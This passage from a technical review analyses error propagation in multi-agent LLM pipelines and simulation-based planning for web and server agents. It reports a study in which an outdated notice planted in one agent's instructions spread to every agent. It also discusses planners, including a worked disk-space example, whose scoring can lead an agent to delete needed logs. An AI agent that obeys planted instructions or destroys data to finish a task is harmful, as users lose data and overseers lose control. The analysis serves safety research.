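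The authors attribute the difference between the predicted 10.6% and the measured 16.2% to reformatted numbers that the gates missed, but the two figures measure different things. Eighty errors got past every gate and only 56 survived, so at least 24 dropped out of the reports without a gate catching them.

The third gate's catch rate of 10.7% is also misleading, because it is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had disappeared before that gate. Singh and Pawar report how many errors remained at each stage, so we can calculate a fairer rate if we assume that each gate flagged only errors in the text it was checking.

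| Gate after | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| Analyst | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| Writer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

Narrative still hides errors on this count, but far fewer than the 89.3% escape rate suggests.

The later gates caught only five new errors, but they may have made the agents act on earlier corrections by repeating them. At least 158 of the errors that the first gate flagged were still in the Analyst's text, so the corrections often had no immediate effect. The biggest drop came after the second gate, when errors fell from 243 to 85. Without gates, they fell only from 319 to 228 at the same step. Nobody ran the pipeline with the first gate alone, so the advice to rely on it is untested.

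It still makes sense to check a claim before a rewrite makes it harder to check. Singh and Pawar extend this to other designs, recommending gates wherever outputs from parallel agents merge and before anything enters shared memory. The reasoning is the same, but the experiments covered only a single line of four agents.

### When another agent corrects an error

Adding agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten topics, with each later agent revising the earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing its claims with reference facts and asking a language model to judge them. Lower scores meant fewer unsupported claims. In three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

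That result doesn't separate the effect of another agent from the effect of a different model. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. In a separate test of six orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when GPT-5.3 went first. The last model in the chain mattered a lot, but revising earlier answers seems to have helped as well.

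Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them and made 19.4% less wrong. It left 21.3% as false as before and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases it spoiled or removed a true claim. These losses help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the hallucination score improved. A single agent with retrieved documents had the highest accuracy in both of the paper's comparisons with other methods.

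The later agents had different means of catching errors in the two studies. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent received the original question and all earlier answers. The topics included photosynthesis and DNA, which are covered well in language models' training data, so a later agent could check a claim against what it had learned. In the financial pipeline, the Reviewer had no source for Boeing's costs and was instructed to check only for consistency, so a report that built consistently on a wrong number would pass. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with deliberately injected errors but give no separate results for them, so their study doesn't show whether such a chain would correct a planted figure.

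An agent assigned to review other agents' work may still lack the evidence to catch a false fact. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six popular multi-agent frameworks they tested, the error reached every agent, even in setups with reviewers or quality-assurance roles. An accidental error in an ordinary message might spread less easily, because agents tend to treat their instructions as authoritative.

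How the agents are connected also affects how far an error spreads. In two frameworks where a supervisor passes information between workers, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent. An error that started with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A supervisor's output is therefore a good place for a resource-intensive check.

Xie and colleagues model repeated exposure with a simple formula. Suppose an agent reads $k$ others that hold a false belief, and each independently persuades it with probability $\beta$. Its chance of adopting the belief in that round is

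$$1 - (1-\beta)^k.$$

In groups where the agents broadcast to each other, the best fit was $\beta = 0.37$. At that value, one source persuades an agent 37% of the time, three sources 75% and five sources 90%. The fitted rates at which agents abandon the belief were between 0 and 2.5% per round, so these agents almost never recovered.

Three agents that repeat the same outdated notice provide no more evidence than one. In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) warn against treating consensus as confidence, because agents with the same biases can agree on the same error. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents may store unverified claims and reuse them later, so a false belief can outlast the conversation that produced it.

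An agent is thus more likely to correct another agent's error if it has evidence that did not come through that agent, such as the filing, a fresh tool result or reliable knowledge from training. Without such evidence, it can catch contradictions and absurd numbers, but it will tend to endorse a false claim that fits the rest of the text.

### Finding the first error afterwards

When a final report is wrong, someone has to find where the error began. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one where correcting the agent's mistake, then continuing the run from there, would make the final answer right. In the Boeing example, this is the Researcher's cost figure. Correcting only the Analyst's percentage would leave the wrong cost in the report.

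Liu and colleagues collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, and 443 of them ended in a wrong answer. Human annotators labelled the steps responsible for the wrong answers, with help from reasoning drafted by two language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested with a standard prompt, finding the right step in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 reached 42.7% when it read each run one step at a time and 32.7% when it read the whole run at once, but reading step by step used more than three times as many tokens.

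Longer runs were harder, with GPT-5's accuracy under the standard prompt falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Mistakes in using tools were the hardest to trace, and the five commercial models averaged only 11.6% on them. Liu and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult by removing every run on which four language models agreed about the verdict and the responsible step, and the models tested date from 2025. Even so, the annotators initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases, which suggests that the responsible step is often hard to identify after the fact.

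### Passing on sources and confidence

An error would be easier to trace if every claim carried a record of where it came from. Cao and Dou (2026) tested such a record in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Five agents in turn received each claim and wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next agent, although none could verify the claim. In one version the agents passed on only text, and in the other they also passed on the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

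When the same model filled all five places, 62.67% of the text-only claims kept their original meaning to the end, compared with 96.95% of the claims with a record. With five different models, the figures were 31.33% and 95.73%. Agents also added far fewer unsupported details when claims had a record.

These results concern how faithfully agents copy a claim. The next agent can see from the record that a claim lacks support, but as Cao and Dou acknowledge, the record doesn't make the claim true or stop it from spreading. They used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They also didn't test the parts of the record separately, so some of the benefit may come just from giving the claim its own field, which an agent can copy instead of writing a new summary each time.

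For the Boeing report, a useful record would attach the two cost figures, the formula and the page of the filing to the 8.3%. A gate after the Writer could then look up the figures and recompute the percentage, which is impossible from the prose alone. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) proposes similar records for handovers between people and AI systems, containing typed facts, their sources, the time at which each fact holds and explicit conflicts. Singh and Pawar mention structured handoffs, which they did not test, as a possible alternative to their gates.

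Labels are more useful when the system acts on them. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradicted claims back for correction. Depending on the setting, it either checks uncertain claims or forwards them with a warning. In their tests with planted errors, the layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

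If agents passed on their confidence with each claim, a derived claim would not look more certain than its inputs. Uncertainty compounds here as it does over the steps of a long run, so a change computed from two doubtful figures is usually more doubtful than either figure. The Writer should have that information before it explains the change. But confidence helps only if it is well calibrated, and a Researcher that misreads a table may report the wrong number with high confidence.

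A source is more useful because the next agent can check it, but only by opening the document. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes between having a citation, citing a relevant source and citing a source that supports the claim. A link to the correct Boeing filing beside the $71.2 billion figure would be a relevant citation, but the filing would not support the figure.

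## Choosing an action by simulating its outcomes

A gate can check Boeing's costs against a filing because the filing already exists. Nobody can look up the result of a command before it runs, so an agent that compares several commands has to predict what each one would do. Planners built on language models mostly use some version of this loop:

```
context = task + first observation
repeat until the task is done or the steps run out:
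    candidates = propose(context, k)
    for each a in candidates:
        rollout = [ W(context, a) ]               # predicted result of a
        repeat d - 1 times:
            b = propose(context + rollout, 1)     # imagined next action
            add b and W(context + rollout, b) to rollout
        value[a] = score(task, rollout)
    best = candidate with the highest value
    observation = execute(best)                   # the only real action
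    add best and observation to context
```

Here $k$ is the number of candidates and $d$ is the lookahead depth (written $H$ in the earlier formulas). Only `execute` changes the real environment. The agent uses the imagined later actions to judge the first one and then discards them.

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SIMURA*, write the ideal version of this choice as a maximisation. In slightly simpler notation, the agent looks for the actions that achieve

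$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+d-1}} \ \mathbb{E}_W\left[\ \sum_{i=1}^{d-1}\gamma^{i}\,r(\hat s_{t+i}) + \gamma^{d}\,V(\hat s_{t+d})\right].$$

The reward for reaching a predicted state is $r$, and $V$ estimates the total reward from the last predicted state onwards. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_W$ averages over the world model's predicted outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At a depth of one the sum is empty, so the choice depends entirely on $V$.

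Planners can't solve this exactly for a web browser because it allows too many sequences of actions. Instead, they compare a few sampled candidates, using a language model to rate how promising the predicted states look. This rating replaces both $r$ and $V$.

### Counting the model calls

A reactive agent makes one model call per step. The loop above makes one call to propose $k$ candidates, $kd$ calls to the world model, $k(d-1)$ calls to imagine later actions and $k$ calls to score the rollouts:

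$$1 + kd + k(d-1) + k = 1 + 2kd.$$

With three candidates and a depth of one, the planner makes seven calls. The number of calls grows linearly with depth if each candidate gets a single rollout, but exponentially if the planner proposes $k$ new actions at every predicted state and follows all of them.

| Candidates | Depth | Calls with one rollout each | Calls with a full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
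| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 79 |
| 8 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 8 | 3 | 49 | 1,169 |

Planners often repeat the predictions and scores to average out noise. With $m$ rollouts per candidate and $n$ scores per rollout, the total number of calls becomes $1 + km(2d-1+n)$. To control costs, *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) reproduced Gu and colleagues' WebDreamer with one rollout per candidate and three scores. With three candidates and a depth of one, this takes 13 calls, plus one that WebDreamer uses to filter the candidates.

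Calls are only a rough measure of cost, because some are much longer than others and a planner can run many of them in parallel. Still, they help explain why several recent planners, including WebDreamer, look only one step ahead. (Predictions also get less reliable with depth.)

### Scoring the three disk-space actions

On the full server, the agent can delete the cache, delete the logs or move the archive. Suppose that it predicts two numbers for each action: $G$, the probability that the disk ends up below 80 per cent full, and $L$, the probability that the action destroys something that people need and can't restore. The score is

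$$\mathrm{score}(a) = G(a) - \rho\, L(a),$$

where $\rho$ says how bad such a loss is compared with how good it is to finish the task. All the numbers here are invented.

| Action | $G$ | $L$ | Score with $\rho = 0$ | Score with $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cache | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Delete the logs | 0.98 | 0.60 | **0.98** | 0.38 |
| Move the archive | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | **0.88** |

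Moving the archive has a lower $G$ because the second disk might be too small. If the score ignores losses, the agent deletes the logs, since that is the surest way to free the space, but with $\rho = 1$ it moves the archive.

The exact penalty matters little here. The two actions tie when $0.98 - 0.60\rho = 0.90 - 0.02\rho$, which gives $\rho \approx 0.14$. The agent therefore deletes the logs only if the penalty for losing them is less than about a seventh of the value of finishing the task. If $\rho$ is above 45, even the small risk of moving the archive is too great, and the agent deletes the cache, which is safe but doesn't solve the problem.

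A false prediction does more damage than a badly chosen penalty. If the world model wrongly predicts that the logs have a backup, $L$ for deleting them might fall to 0.02, the same as for moving the archive. The agent then deletes the logs at every $\rho$ below 49 and goes back to the useless cache above that, so no setting of the penalty makes it move the archive.

### Tree search inside the model's own predictions

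*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), an early planner of this kind that searched a tree of predictions before giving an answer. RAP used one language model, LLaMA-33B, both to propose actions and to predict the resulting states.

The main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving up to five blocks into a required arrangement. RAP explored the possible moves with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Each iteration of the search has four phases.

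1. **Selection.** The search follows promising branches from the present state to the edge of the tree built so far.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several actions from that state and predicts the result of each.
3. **Simulation.** The model continues from there, choosing actions and predicting results, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. **Back-propagation.** The search uses the rewards along this path to update $Q(s,a)$, its running estimate of how good each action on the path is.

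Selection has to balance actions that look good against actions that the search has barely examined. RAP uses the standard formula for this:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left[ Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\ \right]$$

$N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried action $a$ there, and $w$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose the search has tried moving the archive four times, with an average value of 0.7, and deleting the logs once, with a value of 0.5. With $w = 1$, moving the archive scores $0.7 + \sqrt{\ln 5 / 4} \approx 1.33$ and deleting the logs scores $0.5 + \sqrt{\ln 5} \approx 1.77$, so the search tries deleting the logs again. This is harmless in a simulation, but the same rule applied to a real server would delete the logs just to get a better estimate of that action's value.

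After 20 iterations, RAP solved all the Blocksworld problems that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. RAP's underlying language model solved 17%, 2% and none with chain-of-thought prompting alone. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% with the same prompting.

RAP had advantages in these comparisons besides more computation. Hao and colleagues generated the list of legal moves from the puzzle's rules, and RAP's score compared each predicted arrangement with the goal. The chain-of-thought models had to work out for themselves which moves were legal and how close each arrangement was to the goal. RAP also returned a complete plan without acting or observing as it planned. That works for a puzzle with fixed, known rules, but on a changing website the plan would soon be out of date.

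### WebDreamer and search on real pages

Instead of simulating actions, an agent can try them for real. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that does this on test copies of websites. The search keeps a list of pages it has reached, takes the most promising one, and has a language model score it. It then executes up to five candidate actions from that page and adds the resulting pages to the list. It repeats this until a page scores high enough or it has examined 20 pages, then returns to the best one. The search raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of visual web tasks.

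WebDreamer predicts the pages that actions would lead to instead of visiting them. After dropping irrelevant candidates, it scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages the scores over several simulations. In one illustration, clicking "Electronics" scores 0.8, higher than clicking "Office Products" or typing "Disk" into a text box.

Gu and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks at a depth of one, using GPT-4o for the agent, the predictions and the scores.

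| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Real tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of three sites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |

The relative gains of 34%, 42% and 24% come from a small number of tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, WebDreamer solved 26 tasks and the reactive agent 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all three benchmarks, WebDreamer solved 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent 88, which is harder to explain by chance. Online-Mind2Web also relies on an automatic judge that agrees with people 85% of the time.

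WebDreamer's predictions seem to have helped it beyond the benefit of giving its candidate actions a second look. Gu and colleagues tested this on the shopping tasks by removing the simulation and having the model score the proposed actions directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than WebDreamer. Dreamer-7B, a small model trained specifically as a world model, came close to GPT-4o on the two live benchmarks.

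The claim that WebDreamer is 4 to 5 times more efficient than tree search refers to the time per task on VisualWebArena.

| Site | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Real tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 68 s | 184 s | 749 s |
| Reddit | 84 s | 234 s | 972 s |
| Shopping | 88 s | 179 s | 786 s |

By these figures, tree search took 4.1 to 4.4 times as long as WebDreamer, partly because it had to reset the site and replay its actions whenever it backtracked. But WebDreamer took 2.0 to 2.8 times as long as the reactive agent, so the comparison between those two didn't use equal computation either. We don't know how well the reactive agent would have done with the same extra time, which it could have used, for example, to sample several actions and take the most common one.

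Real tree search has also improved since then. *WebOperator* (2025) combines it with safer backtracking and reports 54.6% on WebArena, a related benchmark, using GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps. Koh and colleagues' search reached 19.2% on the same benchmark. WebDreamer scored slightly below tree search in 2024, but that small gap may understate what real search can do in environments that allow it.

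### SiRA's plans in ordinary language

WebDreamer predicts the effects of specific clicks and keystrokes, while SiRA, which Deng, Hou and colleagues first called SIMURA, plans with broader intentions. One SiRA module summarises the web page in words and adds the summary to a memory of earlier pages and actions. Another proposes intentions such as "select the 'Cheapest' tab". For each intention, a world model predicts the next summary and a critic rates how far that outcome would advance the goal. A final module turns the chosen intention into a command such as `click('128')`.

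The summaries leave out advertisements and other details that don't matter for the decision. An intention can also cover several clicks, so one predicted step may extend further ahead than a WebDreamer step. But the planner can't use anything missing from the summary. If the summary of a booking page omits "non-refundable", the critic can't count that against the booking.

Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o for every module and tested SiRA on 90 flight-search questions with three to eight constraints each, such as a non-stop economy flight leaving after 8 AM. The widely quoted rise from 0% to 32.2% is measured against a different agent, OpenHands BrowsingAgent. A fairer baseline is SiRA with the simulation switched off, so that it follows its first proposal.

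| Agent | Correct | Returned an answer | Stopped for repeating an action | Stopped for action errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowsingAgent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.3% |
| SiRA without simulation | 14.4% | 16.7% | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| SiRA with simulation | 32.2% | 38.9% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The rest of the design, which mostly stopped the agent from issuing invalid commands, therefore raised the score from 0% to 14.4%, nearly half of the total rise. Simulation raised it from 14.4% to 32.2%, or from 13 correct answers to 29.

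Simulation seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from getting stuck. The agent got more questions right with simulation because it reached an answer more often, although 83% of those answers were correct, compared with 87% without simulation. A language model judged all the answers, because live flight data has no fixed answer key.

The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On 100 FanOutQA questions, which require facts from several web pages, simulation raised accuracy from 20.2% to 29.8%. On 100 WebArena tasks, it raised success from 19% to 23%.

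SiRA used much more computation than its matched baseline. At each step it sampled 20 proposals, merged the duplicates and scored each predicted state 20 times. If four distinct actions remained after merging, the step would take 20 proposals, 4 predictions and 80 scores, compared with a single proposal for the baseline. The published comparisons don't include a version that takes a majority vote over the 20 proposals, which would have shown how much of the gain came from sampling alone.

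Deng, Hou and colleagues also tested the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini as reactive planners. o1 answered only 1.1% of the flight questions correctly, and o3-mini only 3.3%. On the *SiRA* project page, they conclude that more internal computation doesn't substitute for explicit simulation. The results are too odd to support that conclusion, because both models did far worse than GPT-4o in the same role, and about 80% of their runs ended in repeated actions or at the step limit. Prompts written for GPT-4o may have suited them badly.

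### Weighing the candidates instead of picking the best

WebDreamer and SiRA both take the candidate with the highest score, however small its lead. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, convert the scores into weights, a method that they adapted from robot control. The model proposes up to eight actions, predicts one step ahead for each, and gives each a cost $C$ from 0 to 100 for its expected progress and risk. Candidate $k$ then gets the weight

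$$w_k = \frac{e^{-C_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\lambda}}.$$

A small $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest-cost action, and a large one spreads the weight more evenly. Converting the disk scores for $\rho = 1$ to costs with $C = 100(1 - \text{score})$ gives 12 for moving the archive, 62 for deleting the logs and 100 for deleting the cache. With $\lambda = 10$, the value Lu and colleagues use, moving the archive gets 99% of the weight. With $\lambda = 50$, it gets 65% and deleting the logs gets 24%.

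A final call gives the model the candidates, the predictions and the weights. The model can then choose any candidate, whatever its weight, or write a new action. In the trials with Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, it followed the highest weight in 78 to 84% of decisions and executed an action that was not among the candidates in 1.6 to 6.0%. Writing a new action can help when the candidates are poor, but it also means that the agent sometimes takes an action it hasn't simulated. A system that relies on predictions to prevent irreversible losses should simulate any new action before executing it.

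Lu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the chosen action can be than any alternative, including the best one:

$$\text{extra cost} \ \le\ \delta_{\text{selection}} + \Delta_{\text{coverage}} + 2\epsilon + \lambda \ln N$$

The selection term measures how much worse the final call does than following the weights, so it is negative when the call does better. The coverage term is the gap between the best candidate and the alternative. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any candidate's predicted cost, and $N$ is the number of candidates. With $\lambda = 10$ and eight candidates, the last term alone is about 21 points out of 100, so the bound is loose and is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. For example, a better world model reduces $\epsilon$, but it can't help if the agent never proposes moving the archive.

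On ALFWorld, the household text game, the planner solved 65.7% of the tasks in one attempt with Gemma, compared with 20.1% for ReAct. The figures were 64.9% and 38.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and 28.4% and 14.9% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, the planner gained 15.6 points with Gemma and 4.5 with GPT-5.4-mini, but lost 2.2 with Qwen.

Comparing candidates explains little of this gain. With only one candidate per step, the Gemma planner solved 60.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, so the other seven candidates added 5.3 points. The planner also keeps a memory of earlier tasks, which ReAct lacked, but it solved 56.7% without that memory. Most of the gain must come from something else, such as the extra calls, the prompts or the prediction for a single action. The published ablations can't separate these causes because they vary the candidates, the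 weights and the memory but always keep the predictions.

The baseline also looks weak. In 2022, ReAct averaged 57% on 134 ALFWorld games with the much older PaLM model. Different prompts and step limits may explain the gap, but they make the 45-point improvement hard to interpret.

The planner took 6.72 seconds per step, 13 times as long as ReAct. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues suggest that such extra search is most useful when the planner can draw on facts from earlier attempts. Lu and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their two kinds of memory together raised the average success rate on the two games from 47.8% to 56.2%, but each kind alone made the planner worse on one of the games.

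### When the agent cannot go back

Simulating actions has the clearest advantage over trying them for real when they can't be undone, such as deleting the logs on a server without a snapshot, because a simulating agent executes only the action it chooses.

Searching on the real site also takes more actions, which raises the risk of an accident. On the shopping site, tree search took an average of 11.4 steps per task and WebDreamer took 4.5. Suppose 2% of steps on a live shop accidentally did something irreversible, such as submitting an order. The chance of at least one accident per task would be $1 - 0.98^{11.4}$, or about 21%, for tree search and about 9% for WebDreamer. WebDreamer would do no better than the reactive agent, which also took 4.5 steps, unless its predictions steered it away from such steps.

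Its score gives it little reason to avoid them, because the three levels (complete, on track and incorrect) measure only progress towards the task. SiRA's critic likewise judges progress towards the goal, so both systems are like the disk agent with $\rho = 0$. They avoid damage from the actions they reject, but they can still choose a destructive action if it gets the task done. Lu and colleagues' evaluator does consider risk, but they tested it only in text games, where mistakes have no lasting effect. All three studies report how often the agent succeeded, but none reports how much harm it avoided, so the safety advantage of simulation is supported more by the argument than by measurements.

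An agent can safely try its actions for real in an environment that people can reset, such as a test copy of a website or a program under version control, so simulating them first is worthwhile only if it saves time.

### Do the gains carry over to current models?

WebDreamer's and SiRA's main results come from GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. Simulation could help newer models less, because they make fewer of the mistakes it catches and often consider consequences in their ordinary reasoning. But it could help them more if they predict and judge outcomes better.

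Early signs suggested that the gains might be fragile. Deng and colleagues noticed in 2024 that SiRA's planner did worse on newer versions of GPT-4o, possibly because further training had changed how the model responded to the same prompts. A method that depends heavily on one version of a model may need new prompts with every update.

Later tests of the same idea found small effects. *WebWorld* (2026) applied WebDreamer-style lookahead to MiniWob, a set of simple web tasks. With GPT-4o making the predictions and scoring them, success fell by 0.5 points. With GPT-5 predicting and GPT-4o comparing the outcomes in pairs, it rose by 0.2. The best combination, *WebWorld*'s own trained world model with GPT-5 as the judge, gained 3.2 points, while the same world model with GPT-4o as the judge gained 1.2. In this test, a better judge helped more than a better predictor. But the reactive agent already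 solved about 64% of these tasks, and simple tasks may leave little for planning to improve.

Other recent papers reach similar conclusions, including *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) and *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), which reran WebDreamer on desktop tasks for agents that had tutorials.

SiRA's developers have moved away from simulating at every step. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that constant simulation can take a prohibitive amount of computation when a situation doesn't call for a new plan. They trained Qwen3 models to decide at each turn whether to plan and, when they do, to write the proposed actions and predicted states into their reasoning. The tasks were questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research.

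The predictions made little difference at first for the experimenters' 30-billion-parameter model. After training on worked examples that included predicted states, it answered 66.6% of the questions correctly. It scored 65.2% when the experimenters replaced the predicted states with unstructured text, and 65.3% when they trained it on ordinary reasoning. Differences this small on 330 questions could be chance. The examples also kept the original reasoning, which may have contained informal predictions.

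A comparison after reinforcement learning was more favourable to the new design. An 8-billion-parameter model with the design reached 56.2%, while the same base model with ordinary reasoning reached 47.6% and used about 50% more tokens. This comparison tests the whole design, including the choice of when to plan and the worked examples used in training, so it doesn't isolate the value of prediction.

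GPT-4o's gain of 4 to 18 percentage points from simulation therefore seems a poor guide to what a current agent would gain. A convincing test would compare two versions of an agent that use the same current model and the same number of calls. One version would use its calls to predict the outcomes of its actions, and the other would use them to resample and rescore its actions.

Simulation lets an agent reject an action without trying it, regardless of the model's age. An agent could get most of this protection with little computation by simulating only before steps it can't undo, such as deleting logs, and not before steps like listing a directory. A learned rule for when to plan won't necessarily work this way. Deng and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers in the right format, which doesn't encourage more careful planning when a mistake would be permanent.

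## Where predictions come from and how accurate they are

WebDreamer and SiRA got their predictions by prompting a language model, which is only one way to build a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. Agents that work with software mostly get their predictions from a prompted LLM, a model trained on records of past actions, their own weights, or a copy of the real environment.

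A good prediction requires knowing how systems of a given type behave, for example that deleting a file frees disk space. It also requires facts about the particular system, such as whether this server's logs have a backup. A model can learn general behaviour from text or records, but it has to get facts about a particular system from that system.

### Prompting a language model

A prompted world model receives a description of the current state and a candidate action, and returns a prediction as text. WebDreamer used GPT-4o in this way without special training, relying on what the model had already learned about websites. In an example from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o's prediction for a click on "Dosage" described the important information on the next page but also included irrelevant details about the web address and layout.

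Alibaba's Qwen team tested such predictions on a larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team recorded agents working on nine established benchmarks. It then gave a model the recorded history up to some point and the agent's next action, and asked it to predict what the environment would return. GPT-5.2 rated each of the 2,170 predictions against the real result for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

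GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, the highest score of any prompted model. Its scores ranged from 37.3 for web searches to 70.1 for calls to software tools. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.6, slightly less than the older Opus 4.6, so newer models don't always predict better. These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. Two other judge models ranked the predictors in nearly the same order but gave them different scores.

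The rating rules also make a high score weaker evidence of safety. The judge required an exact match for anything the model could work out, such as the result of a calculation. It accepted any plausible answer in the right format for details the model could not work out, such as the contents of files already on the machine. This is reasonable for a simulator used to train agents. But the agent on the full server needs a correct prediction of whether a backup of the logs exists, and a model that invented a plausible backup could still get a good rating.

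*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) studied the narrower problem of predicting what a machine-learning program will print when it runs. The model reads the program's code, a description of the data, the list of installed packages and the time limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the better of two prompted models, got the printed output right for 41.1% of 1,700 programs, according to an LLM judge. It predicted the program's score on held-out data to within 5% in 18.6% of cases. Copying the score of the most similar program on record came that close in 55.6% of cases, so for this kind of prediction, records of similar programs were more useful than general knowledge of programming.

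A single prediction can also miss a risk. Suppose that moving the archive fails 10% of the time, and that the model predicts failure equally often. Even if the planner samples three predictions, the chance that at least one shows a failure is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. The planner will usually get three successes and treat the move as safe.

### Learning from recorded actions

Developers can train a model on transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed, instead of relying on an LLM's existing knowledge. The reinforcement learning systems Dreamer and MuZero made this approach well known. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned a compact representation of images and how actions change it, then improved its policy on sequences predicted by the model. MuZero predicts only what its search uses, such as the reward, the promising moves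 and the value of the position, rather than what the next chessboard will look like.

For web pages, somebody first has to collect the transitions. Gu and colleagues generated 3.1 million of them to train Dreamer-7B.

1. Their program picked starting pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
2. It clicked, hovered, typed and selected options at random, favouring common actions and elements that had just appeared. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote sensible search queries.
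3. It took a screenshot before and after each action.
4. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that reads images, compared the two screenshots and described what had changed.
5. After filtering, the researchers trained the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B to write the same description from the first screenshot and the action alone.

Dreamer-7B could learn the mistakes of the model that wrote the descriptions. But describing a change from two screenshots is much easier than predicting it from one, which may explain why Dreamer-7B ended up a slightly better predictor than Qwen2-VL-72B, the larger model that wrote its training data. WebDreamer solved 21.9% of the VisualWebArena tasks with Dreamer-7B and 21.0% with Qwen2-VL-72B, and the difference was 4 to 6 points on the live sites. These figures measure the planner's success, so they are only indirect evidence of how often the predictions were right.

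Training Dreamer-7B further on a particular site helped a little. Gu and colleagues collected another 25,000 interactions for each of VisualWebArena's three sites and trained a separate version of the model for each. Overall success rose from 21.9% to 23.2%, a difference of about three tasks. The success rate didn't change on the Reddit copy, whose long, text-heavy pages may be hard for a small model to read.

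The Qwen team trained its world models on more than 10 million recorded runs from seven types of environment, including terminals, phones and web browsers. The models first learned to continue the records, then to reason about what an action would do before predicting the result. Finally, the team trained them with reinforcement learning, mostly using ratings from an LLM judge as the reward. The table compares the larger world model with the best prompted models on the four text-based environments.

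| Environment | Best prompted frontier model | Qwen3.5-397B before this training | The same model after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 70.1 | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| Web search | 37.3 | 30.8 | 37.8 |
| Terminal | 59.2 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| Software engineering | 66.3 | 64.4 | 68.5 |

Across all seven environments, training raised this model's average from 54.7 to 58.7, just above GPT-5.4's 58.3. The smaller 35-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 47.7 to 56.4. Training can make a small model nearly as good a predictor as a much larger prompted one. Prediction is still hard, especially for web search, where accuracy depends on knowledge of what the web currently contains.

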